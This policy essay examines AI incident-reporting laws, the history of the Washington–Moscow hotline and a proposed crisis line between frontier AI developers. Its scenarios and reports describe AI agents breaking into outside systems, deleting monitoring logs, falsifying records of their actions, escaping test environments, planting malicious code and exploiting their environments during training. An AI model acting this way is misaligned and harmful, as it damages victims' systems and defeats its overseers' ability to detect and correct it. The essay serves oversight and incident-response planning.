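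Congress could also weaken the state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks and let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI, so the state laws may well survive because no federal law replaces them.

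### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a Californian company uses an unreleased model internally as an agent. On day 0 the agent breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and reads maintenance records for medical equipment. It changes nothing, and nobody is harmed. The company discovers the break-in on day 40, while reviewing old transcripts.

If the agent did not try to hide what it did, California requires no report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive its developer. New York's law would not require one either once it is in force.

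Suppose the agent also deleted the log entries that the company's monitoring relies on. This could be the fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury. The company would have to decide whether the deletion demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law does not define. Its safety staff might argue that a model able to hide this break-in could hide a far worse one. Its lawyers might reply that breaking into maintenance records is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. If the safety staff prevail, the company would have to report to California by day 55. It would also have to report to New York by day 43 if it had the essential facts on day 40 and the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

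The European code could require a report even without the deletion. If the company follows the code and the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due by day 45. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that the company uses only internally. The high-risk rules would not apply, because nobody has put this agent on the market for a high-risk use.

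Moran's bill would probably cover the break-in if Commerce had designated the model, because an agent that deletes logs is evading oversight and one that breaks into a hospital has shown that it can attack critical infrastructure. The report would be due by day 47. The company might also be sued over the break-in under the Hawley–Murphy bill, but the suit would be harder to win because the break-in did no damage.

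None of these deadlines takes account of the first 40 days. A developer that rarely checks its transcripts gets a later deadline. California addresses this indirectly by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents and fining them if they do not follow their own procedures. But a developer with a weak procedure can still comply with it.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap. Suppose the agent could still alter the settings on the hospital's ventilators when the company found it. This is clearly an imminent risk to life, but both state laws apply the 24-hour deadline only to a critical safety incident. If nobody has yet been hurt and the agent has not deceived its developer, the event does not seem to qualify. A court might read the rule more broadly, but a duty officer should not have to guess whether it would.

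The real incidents of 2026 fit these definitions poorly too. The false murder tip deceived the police, but the law covers deception of the developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and OpenAI's 29-day wait before telling Australia probably wouldn't have broken either state's reporting rule. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to fitting them, because agents tried to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI may have reported it to California, but such reports are confidential, so the public cannot check.

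### What the recipient can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office will also publish a yearly summary without company names. New York's office has wider discretion to share reports with other government bodies, and its first yearly summary is due in 2028.

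Neither law expressly lets the office that receives a report order a developer to stop a model or hand over its logs. California's list of permitted recipients also leaves out the victim, other developers and foreign governments. In the hospital example, the state could know about the break-in for weeks while the hospital did not. A yearly summary would reach other developers too late for them to fix the same weakness. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the federal government to tell the public more about such incidents.

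The offices have some useful information before an incident. Large developers must send them summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York also requires each large developer to name three people who will answer official questions. These lists could start an emergency directory, though the law does not require those people to answer at night.

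Members of the public can report to both offices, so the hospital could file a report itself if it noticed the intruder. The hospital would probably not know whose agent it was, just as Hugging Face did not at first.

### Whether Washington could handle the call

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would detect and handle three imagined emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. In the first, a company uses its newest model to speed up its own research tenfold. The company's evaluators admit they would not be able to tell if the model lied to them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

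For that case, Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt development of the model, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours. The government would have struggled to do this because developers gave its testers access only voluntarily, and AI did not appear in the National Preparedness Report, its survey of its readiness for disasters. The formal reports that existed came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

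Their ten recommendations included a hotline with staff trained to recognise an AI emergency, an AI emergency unit, regular drills and a clear division of responsibility among agencies. They also proposed regularly interviewing the leading developers' researchers, who often notice warning signs first, and placing government auditors inside the companies.

Some of this has begun. California has an office that accepts reports, New York's law creates another, and the Department of Commerce has its own AI safety researchers. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House pledge on internal controls and outside auditors. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it, saying companies could simply stop being "morally bound".

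On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). Having a senior official in charge may reduce the confusion over responsibility that worried Wasil and colleagues. The force would still need a phone number that a trained person answers at night, and an agreement with Commerce about who leads when a developer calls. It should also be able to take reports without relying on ordinary government networks. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to hack the Department of Commerce, which would receive reports under Moran's bill.

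### China's emergency planning

China began with the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 its new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

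The most detailed document is the national standards committee's 2025 guide for generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues describe ten categories of incident in it, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. The guide follows the four phases of China's emergency law:

1. Prevention and preparedness, including investment before anything goes wrong.
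2. Monitoring and early warning, with automated checks on what goes into a model and what comes out.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction, when the company assesses how well it responded.

This gives Chinese officials and companies a common scale, which American developers still lack. But the guide is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The binding rules on generative AI focus on services offered to the public, so they could easily miss a system like the hospital agent, which works inside its developer's own network.

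Chinese regulators have shown that they can move quickly once a problem is visible. In early 2026 many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an openly available AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete important emails or data, and the authorities soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Regulators could see that people were using OpenClaw, but they would need a developer to tell them about an unreleased model. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and the authorities for this purpose. They also report that China already requires some incident reporting, but they consider its preparations for catastrophic risk underdeveloped.

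### A short notice first, a full report later

A developer that reports within hours will get some things wrong, but an incomplete warning can still be useful. Hugging Face warned its customers before it knew who had attacked it, and waiting for a complete account would not have made anyone safer.

The people who need the first notice can usually act on very little information, as Services Australia did after a single email. A hospital could begin cutting off an intruding AI agent if it knew when the agent got in, which machine it reached and which password it used. The hospital would not need to know why the agent broke in or whether the developer was negligent. Answering those questions may take months, and a hurried answer could mislead lawmakers or the engineers trying to prevent a repeat.

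It therefore makes sense to separate the first notice from the full report. The first notice could go to the victim and the relevant authority within 24 hours of a credible finding. It would fit on one page and cover what the agent reached, whether it has been stopped, what the recipient should do now, what remains uncertain and whom to call. A full report could follow within about 30 days, with corrections in between. Moran's bill similarly provides for an initial report and later supplements. California and New York allow developers to amend a report but do not require a fuller one.

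A 24-hour rule has drawbacks. If developers sent a notice for every alarm, officials and victims would soon start to ignore them. Developers should therefore confirm that the agent reached an outside victim's system before notifying that victim. This check usually takes much less time than explaining why the agent did it. People also tend to keep repeating the first account they hear. If a developer says on the first day that no patient records were involved, people may repeat the claim long after it has been corrected, so the developer should leave out anything it has not checked.

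Lawyers may object more strongly than engineers. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had published many such signs itself in August. The company replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a detailed public report would help a plaintiff build a case.

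Staying silent also carries legal risks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and a company that conceals an incident risks the same accusation. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer also can't count on secrecy, since the victim may announce the attack first, as Hugging Face did.

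A short notice reduces this conflict because it gives the victim the facts it needs without discussing fault. The European code helps because under it a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York have no equivalent protection, and in both states a report may reach the attorney general, who can sue the company that sent it. Until that changes, developers should expect their lawyers to want to read the first notice, and should agree on its wording in advance. A lawyer who has already approved the wording can check the few facts added to it within an hour.

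## How the Washington–Moscow line worked, and what its record shows

A hotline has to carry questions and answers within minutes, unlike a developer's incident report, which goes one way, to an office that files it. The Washington–Moscow line is the best-documented hotline, and the American government has published the messages from the line's busiest known week, in June 1967.

### Letters in the missile crisis

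In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated largely by letter. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger delivered this letter to the American embassy in Moscow on 26 October at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. It reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours later.

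Such delays were normal. In the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that translating, encoding, decoding and delivering a diplomatic letter took up to 24 hours. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled handing telegrams to a Western Union messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat on the way.

Both leaders began to bypass their own diplomats. On 27 October the Soviet leadership, fearing an invasion of Cuba, broadcast its next letter on the radio instead of waiting for the telegraph, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The letter asked for more, including the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The next day Kennedy answered another broadcast before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House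 published his answer about half an hour before the telegram went to Moscow. Broadcasting is fast, but it makes the terms public, so it is harder for either leader to back down.

Informal contacts were also quick, but it was hard to know whom they spoke for. On 26 October the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington invited a television reporter, John Scali, to lunch and suggested a deal. The intelligence officer was acting on his own initiative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, but Kennedy's advisers read his suggestion and Khrushchev's letter as a coordinated offer.

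### The 1963 agreement

In the months before the Cuban missile crisis, both governments had proposed better communications between leaders as part of wider disarmament plans. After the crisis, they agreed on the line separately from those plans. They signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

The agreement's main text is a few sentences long. Each government had to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The agreement reserves the line for "time of emergency" but does not define an emergency or set detailed triggers. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the United States had thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance.

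The description of the equipment is much longer. The first two columns below summarise the annex to the agreement, as given in The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963). The last column gives the likely benefit.

| Part of the line | What the two sides agreed | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Teleprinters, which type out incoming text. Each country gave the other four sets for its own language, free of charge | Both sides have the exact words |
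| Language | Moscow sends Russian, Washington sends English | The receiver's own translators work from the original |
| Main route | A telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, open in both directions at all times | Neither side has to wait for a connection |
| Second route | A radio link through Tangier, normally for messages between operators | Messages can still get through if the cable fails |
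| Encryption | Coding machines at both ends. Each country prepares the key tapes for its own messages | Outsiders cannot read the messages and would find it hard to forge one |

The key tapes carried random characters that the machines used to scramble and unscramble each message. Each country handed its tapes to the other's embassy in its own capital, so the keys never travelled over the line they protected. Because the secrecy depended on the tapes, neither country had to show the other its military ciphers.

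The second route proved useful when a Danish bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen and when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. Operators tested both routes every day, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines. Other accounts describe hourly test messages, often passages from literature, which gave the translators on duty practice and could not be mistaken for a threat.

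Officials chose text because they thought live conversation through interpreters would lead to more mistakes and heated exchanges. A written message also gives a leader time to consult advisers, and they can all read the same words. The popular image of a red telephone is wrong, though even the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the line a telephone link.

Written messages can also be misunderstood. When President Lyndon Johnson first wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, the American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address him. The Moscow operators replied "Comrade Kosygin", and Johnson's message went out with that greeting. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

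The two countries agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. They then closed the radio link but kept the cable as a backup. In 1986 they added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and drawings. In 2008 they agreed to move the line to an encrypted computer network.

The two governments also separated routine business from emergencies. Since 1988, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals have exchanged the information that arms-control agreements require, such as notice of planned missile launches. The staff who send these notices deal with their counterparts in quiet times as well as tense ones, and officials can sort out a late notice without involving a president.

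### Six days in June 1967

For almost four years the line carried little except tests and New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. On 5 June 1967 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet Union backed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was friendly with Israel. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, first wrote to the Soviet foreign minister through ordinary channels. At 7:59 a.m., Washington received the line's first substantive message, from Kosygin, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The leaders exchanged 20 messages over the next six days.

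Messages travelled much faster than in 1962. Published timings show that five messages from Kosygin on 8 and 10 June took between 10 and 43 minutes to get from the Moscow terminal to Johnson, including a first translation. But the American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had to have the line extended to the White House.

Kosygin opened by asking Johnson to use his influence to stop Israel. Johnson replied about an hour later that he was already pressing for a ceasefire. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, later went through the messages in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* and said the Russians had asked more than once when the president himself would be at the machine.

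On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile the Soviet representative in New York agreed to a ceasefire with no withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies. Johnson's advisers were delighted and decided to hold the Soviets to it, though Thompson thought they would probably have accepted the earlier version. The line had worked, but the Soviet government had been slow to coordinate with its own diplomat, and that changed the terms of the resolution.

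Two days later Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet observers could have thought the planes were attacking Egypt, so Johnson told Kosygin that they were only going to investigate and asked him to inform the right people. Moscow received the message at 11:24 a.m. Washington time. At 12:20 p.m. Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Egypt's president.

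Thompson considered this a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Rusk told senators the next day that the line had served the purpose it was invented for, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. This is probably the best recorded use of the line, because the message concerned a specific misunderstanding and the other side acted on it within an hour.

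But the documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* weaken the case a little, because they show that an American official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same news at 10:15, more than an hour before Johnson's message arrived. The line therefore mattered less for delivering the news than for getting it to Kosygin directly, in Johnson's name.

The message also left out that the fleet commander had that morning authorised pilots to use force if necessary to protect the ship. It described investigation as the sole purpose of the flight. Twelve minutes after Johnson's message went out, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent written confirmation that they had cancelled a similar authorisation. The central assurance was still true, since the Americans had no plan to attack Egypt.

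The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing in Syria. Kosygin warned that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take its own measures, "including military", and that a clash could lead to catastrophe. The message left Moscow at 8:48 a.m. and reached Johnson at 9:05, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Because the message was written rather than spoken through an interpreter, Thompson could check the Russian text to confirm that it said "military".

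Some of Johnson's advisers worried that a polite reply would look like giving in to a threat. He sent a calm one anyway, but at McNamara's suggestion he also turned the American fleet in the Mediterranean towards the fighting. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the movement to Moscow. This let Johnson threaten Moscow while keeping his message over the line reassuring.

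An American official left the meeting to press Israel's ambassador for a ceasefire. Soon afterwards the advisers learned from the televised Security Council session that Israel had accepted the United Nations' arrangements. They put this in the next message to Kosygin, and the tension eased. Some historians think the exchange helped to prevent a confrontation, while others think Kosygin's message made the crisis worse. Both can be partly right. The threat frightened the people in the room, but they also learned from it how much Moscow cared about Syria, which Thompson said had surprised him.

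The public record is much thinner after 1967. FAS mentions that the United States used the line again in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war but gives no details. The Soviet Union reportedly used it on 28 December 1984 to explain that a missile apparently heading for Hamburg was a mistake. If true, this would be an excellent example of a useful warning, but the story seems to rest on a British tabloid report.

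### Calls that nobody answered

A crisis line can fail even when the equipment works, because people may choose not to use it. In 1983 Soviet officials apparently thought a NATO exercise called Able Archer might be preparation for an attack, but neither side is known to have sent a hotline message about it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, even though Pakistan was preparing to strike back.

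The clearest failures involve the United States and China, whose leaders have had a direct link since the late 1990s. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried repeatedly to reach Chinese leaders and got no response. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, complained that the Chinese could be hard to reach by phone when an issue was most difficult. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official in the Biden administration, later said that hotlines to China had rung endlessly in empty rooms.

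In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, and his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry declined, saying that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Refusing to talk can show anger, and a leader who has publicly frozen relations would undermine that message by picking up the phone. This fits the ministry's explanation in 2023, although a government's stated reason need not be its real one. Chinese leaders may also think that a reliable hotline would make US surveillance near their coast less risky, and that American commanders are more cautious when they are unsure how China will respond.

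A third explanation is that the Chinese official who receives a call may lack the authority to say anything useful until the leadership has agreed on a position. This could explain a delay of hours or days better than deliberate silence does, but very little evidence is available from inside the Chinese government.

The two cases also differ from the worst moments of 1967. When the Americans called, the plane was already on the ground and the balloon was in the sea, so Beijing could ignore the calls without expecting a war to start within hours. It might answer a warning about something still happening, but the record gives no strong reason to count on that.

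### How much the record proves

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, reviewed hotlines as a possible way to reduce catastrophic risks. It found a clear rationale for them. Leaders can use a hotline in a crisis to explain what they are doing and correct mistakes, or after war begins to say that an attack is limited or propose terms for stopping. But Founders Pledge found little empirical evidence that hotlines achieve this, and it was not certain that they do more good than harm.

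The reviewers sorted the messages of June 1967 by purpose. They classed 85.7% as crisis management, 4.8% as threats and 9.5% as mixed or unclear. These percentages fit 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, one more than the State Department counted. The figures show what the leaders used the line for, but not whether the messages worked. The single threat probably had more effect than most of the other messages put together.

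The two governments have never published a full list of the line's uses. Officials may be more willing to disclose successes than embarrassments, or may keep the most important successes secret, so the known cases could make the line look more or less useful than it has been.

Even a complete list would leave a harder problem, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline. Most crises end without war anyway. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a serious crisis without a hotline has a one-in-ten chance of leading to war. Ten crises in a row would still end peacefully about 35% of the time:

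0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the chance were one in fifty, they would do so about 82% of the time. A run of peaceful outcomes with a hotline is therefore weak evidence that the hotline helped. Governments that set up a line may also be the ones whose relations are already improving, and leaders who use it may be the ones who most want to avoid a war. By the time Moscow and Washington had satellites for their line, they also had arms-control agreements and faster ordinary diplomacy, which may have helped keep the peace.

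The review still thinks that a line built to survive a nuclear war could be valuable, because it would need to work only very rarely. Its example assumes a 1% annual chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war becomes an all-out one that kills a billion people. If a sturdier line stopped one in every thousand of those escalations, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average:

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 2,000

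The result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, an assumption for which the review has no data. But it does explain why someone might pay for a hotline despite the weak evidence. Existing lines may be poorly suited to this purpose, since their terminals are in capitals that a nuclear war would probably hit.

The reviewers would prefer donors to fund research first. In one proposed experiment, teams play through the same nuclear crisis, some with a hotline and some without. Each game would cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000, so researchers could repeat it often enough to see a pattern, though players would know that no lives were at stake. The reviewers also prioritise finding out why China doesn't answer hotline calls.

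### Features to check in other lines

The evidence is good enough to say that the Washington–Moscow line carried messages quickly and that leaders took them seriously in 1967. It is not good enough to measure how much any part of the arrangement contributed. These four features seem to have mattered most, judging by the cases above:

- Few parties. Two governments had to agree on the equipment, the languages and the keys, and each knew exactly who would receive its message.
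- Fear of the same disaster. After 1962 both sides had reason to think that a misunderstanding could destroy them. Neither the plane on Hainan nor the balloon threatened China and the United States with anything comparable.
- One decision-maker at each end. The agreement required prompt delivery to the head of government, who could order a fleet to turn or press an ally to stop. The muddle over the ceasefire resolution shows that this person also needs to keep the rest of the government informed.
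- Routine use. Operators tested the line constantly even though leaders rarely wrote to each other, and the risk reduction centers later gave officials regular business to exchange. A line that nobody uses between crises may turn out to have a broken cable, an out-of-date contact or, as in 1967, a terminal in the wrong building.

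## A line between developers

The leading AI companies are few enough to share a line like the one between Washington and Moscow. They rely on some of the same free software and cloud computers, so one fault can hurt several of them. But they compete for the same customers, and each might gain if another stopped work. A line between them therefore works best for warnings that a rival can check for itself.

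### What a competitor could use within hours

A warning is worth waking someone for only if the receiver can act on it before the next working day. Four kinds of warning could meet that test.

| What the sender has found | What the receiver could do within hours |
|---|---|
| A supplier or test environment that both companies use is unsafe | Stop its own runs there, change the credentials it gave the supplier, and search its records for agents that got out |
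| The sender's agent has reached the receiver's systems | Cut the agent off, cancel the credentials it used, save the logs and look for earlier visits |
| A training method has produced dangerous conduct | Check whether any current run uses the method, then monitor that run more closely or hold it until research staff arrive |
| A model may have copied itself out of the sender's network | Block the addresses involved and search its own machines for the copied files |

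A warning about a break-in is the most useful, because the receiver may have no other way to find out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could probably do the most about an escaped model, since they rent out the kind of computers it would need.

Warnings about training are less urgent. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting the systems around them when their assigned tools failed. Another developer could check its own training runs for broken tools, but this can usually wait until morning unless the agents have internet access.

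Developers should also be able to use the line to ask questions. Hugging Face's public announcement did not oblige anyone to check their own tests, and OpenAI took four more days to realise that the agents were its own. If Hugging Face could have asked every frontier developer on the day of the announcement whether the agents could be theirs, and each had promised to check, OpenAI might have stopped the test sooner.

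### What already exists

The nearest thing to a crisis line between AI developers is an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve monitoring or prepare incident-response plans. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have told each other about security flaws and exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

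The Forum did not design this agreement for emergencies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing as an "ongoing" exchange and leaves real-time response mainly to the affected developer. It describes no duty officers or urgent channel. The three categories also fit some of the summer's events badly. Members can share evidence that a model is dangerously autonomous, but a contractor's mistake in setting up a test is neither a flaw in a model nor an attempt to steal one.

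Other industries have more practice with urgent warnings. American banks, electricity companies and hospitals exchange news of cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, each serving one industry. Some of these centres keep analysts on duty around the clock, so they are a good model for how to run a line between AI developers. But their members mostly report attacks by outsiders, while a developer using the line would usually be admitting that its own AI had misbehaved.

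Software security also has a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing. In 2024 researchers proposed a similar process for dangerous AI capabilities. If a developer found that its model could help design a pathogen, for example, it would report this to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare defences. This would give defenders more time before a capability became widely known, but it would be a slow way to stop an agent that was already inside another company's network.

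*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. The clearinghouse coordinates work on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers, a narrower job than handling warnings about what AI systems have done.

In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The talks followed a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a US-led standards body, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies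 had discussed creating one. Such a body could set rules for testing and auditing, but that is different from responding to an emergency.

Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* noted that the three companies had published no joint text and had not said whether they would share safety-test results. In October OpenAI promised to announce collaborations with several companies "imminently", according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. None of these accounts mentions a crisis line, and no developer appears to have announced one by the start of December 2026.

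### A working design

The design below is a suggestion that no organisation has adopted. It uses the severity levels suggested earlier for an internal response plan.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | The companies that train frontier models, perhaps eight at first |
| Associates | Cloud providers, model hosts such as Hugging Face, and testing contractors. They can send warnings and questions to every member, and they receive the ones that concern them |
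| Duty officers | One named person and a deputy at each company on every shift, with written authority to send warnings and order narrow containment steps |
| Link | Telephone and encrypted text, on equipment separate from the company's own network. Officers test it daily and confirm a caller's identity by ringing back on a registered number |
| Triggers that oblige a warning | Good evidence of any of the four findings listed above, if another member or associate could act on it within a day |
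| Triggers that permit a message | A suspicion that the sender cannot yet confirm, or a question about an attack of unknown origin |
| Acknowledgement | A person confirms receipt within 15 minutes, or the sender rings the deputy. Within an hour the receiver reports that it is affected, unaffected or still checking |
| Forwarding to government | The sender passes on its own warning within 24 hours, or immediately at level 5. A receiver needs the sender's consent, unless the law requires a report or lives are in danger |

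The Frontier Model Forum would be a practical host for the line, because its members have already signed a sharing agreement and set up the legal and technical arrangements for it. It would need staff on duty at night, or at least a reliable way to reach them. Members should still contact each other directly, so that a warning is not delayed by going through the Forum.

The triggers have to be narrow. If members had sent even one in a hundred of the tens of thousands of events they were reviewing in September, duty officers would have received hundreds of messages and soon stopped reading them carefully. Limiting the line to events that another company could act on within a day should leave far fewer messages. Members can send the rest through the Forum's ordinary exchange.

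The rule on forwarding is a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to extra reporting duties. That is a good reason to leave most forwarding to the sender, which must decide what to report about its own incident anyway. But forwarding only what the law requires would leave out too much. For example, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

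### One warning over 24 hours

In an earlier hypothetical example, a developer, here called Alder, discovers at three in the morning that its agent has planted malicious code in a free software library, here called Gridleaf. Alder's message fits on one page, and the left-hand column can serve as a standard form.

| Field | Alder's warning |
|---|---|
| Sent | 03:40 UTC, by Alder's duty officer |
| What happened | Our agent added malicious code to Gridleaf version 5.2. The code copies passwords from any machine that installs it |
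| How sure we are | Confirmed. The public file matches one in the agent's saved records |
| Is it still happening? | We have stopped the agent. People can still download the file |
| What to check | Machines that installed version 5.2 after 21:15 yesterday. We attach the file's fingerprint and the address it contacts |
| What we ask of you | Nothing beyond these checks. We suggest blocking the address |
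| What we don't know | Whether the agent altered other versions, and why it did this |
| Who may see this | Members' security staff, until the registry removes the file |
| Next message | By 05:40. We attach a number for questions |

Before sending this, Alder's duty officer rings the registry, the website that distributes Gridleaf, because only it can stop further downloads. Two members, Birch and Cedar, acknowledge the warning within ten minutes. Nobody at a third member, Dogwood, answers. At 03:55 Alder rings Dogwood's deputy and learns that the listed officer changed jobs a month ago.

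By 04:40 Cedar has reported that it does not use Gridleaf. Birch has found version 5.2 on 31 machines, blocked the address and begun changing passwords. Dogwood is still checking. At 05:20 the registry removes the file, and at 05:35 Alder sends a correction saying that version 5.1 is affected too. Dogwood finds that version on a computer that holds a password for its model storage.

The registry publishes a warning at 06:00, which gives the members a head start of two hours and 20 minutes. A longer head start would be hard to justify, since thousands of other organisations may use the library. Alder marked its message private only to prevent anyone from exploiting the code while the file was still available.

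At 07:15 Dogwood sends its own warning that somebody has used the stolen password and may have copied a model. By 13:00 the storage records show that the intruder never reached the model files, so Dogwood withdraws the warning. Birch and Cedar have spent part of the morning searching for copies, but the search did little harm. At 02:50 the next morning Alder sends its warning and the correction to its government contact. Alder still doesn't know why the agent planted the code.

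### A contractor with several customers

Lau and colleagues reported that, in the break-ins Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A line between developers might have helped if, for example, four of them, including Anthropic, had used the same contractor for similar tests.

If Anthropic had warned the other three as soon as it understood the fault, they could have stopped their tests with the contractor that day. They could also have asked the contractor to keep its logs, which it might otherwise have deleted, and searched their own transcripts back to April. Any developer that found a break-in could then have told the victim sooner. The four could also have sent the contractor one list of questions instead of four, which matters if the contractor has only a few engineers.

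A private warning would probably have given the other developers only days of extra notice, between the discovery and Anthropic's public disclosure on 30 July. It could not have undone break-ins that had begun in April. It would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over and had started in OpenAI's own test environment. If the misunderstanding concerned only Anthropic's instructions to the contractor, the other three developers might have searched for weeks and found nothing.

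A warning in April would have been much more useful, but somebody would have had to notice the problem by then. The contractor might have been best placed to do so, since it would know which customers used the same set-up. Developers could therefore require contractors to report any escape to every affected customer within 24 hours. This is cheaper than a new line and would cover customers that don't belong to the line. A line would still help when the contractor is slow to answer or disputes that anything went wrong.

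### Obstacles

Competition law is the obstacle companies mention most. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unfairly restrict trade, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. Some sharing of information about AI security risks is presumably already legal, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, but company lawyers are not sure enough to let researchers simply call their counterparts. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and an official opinion on a particular plan can take months.

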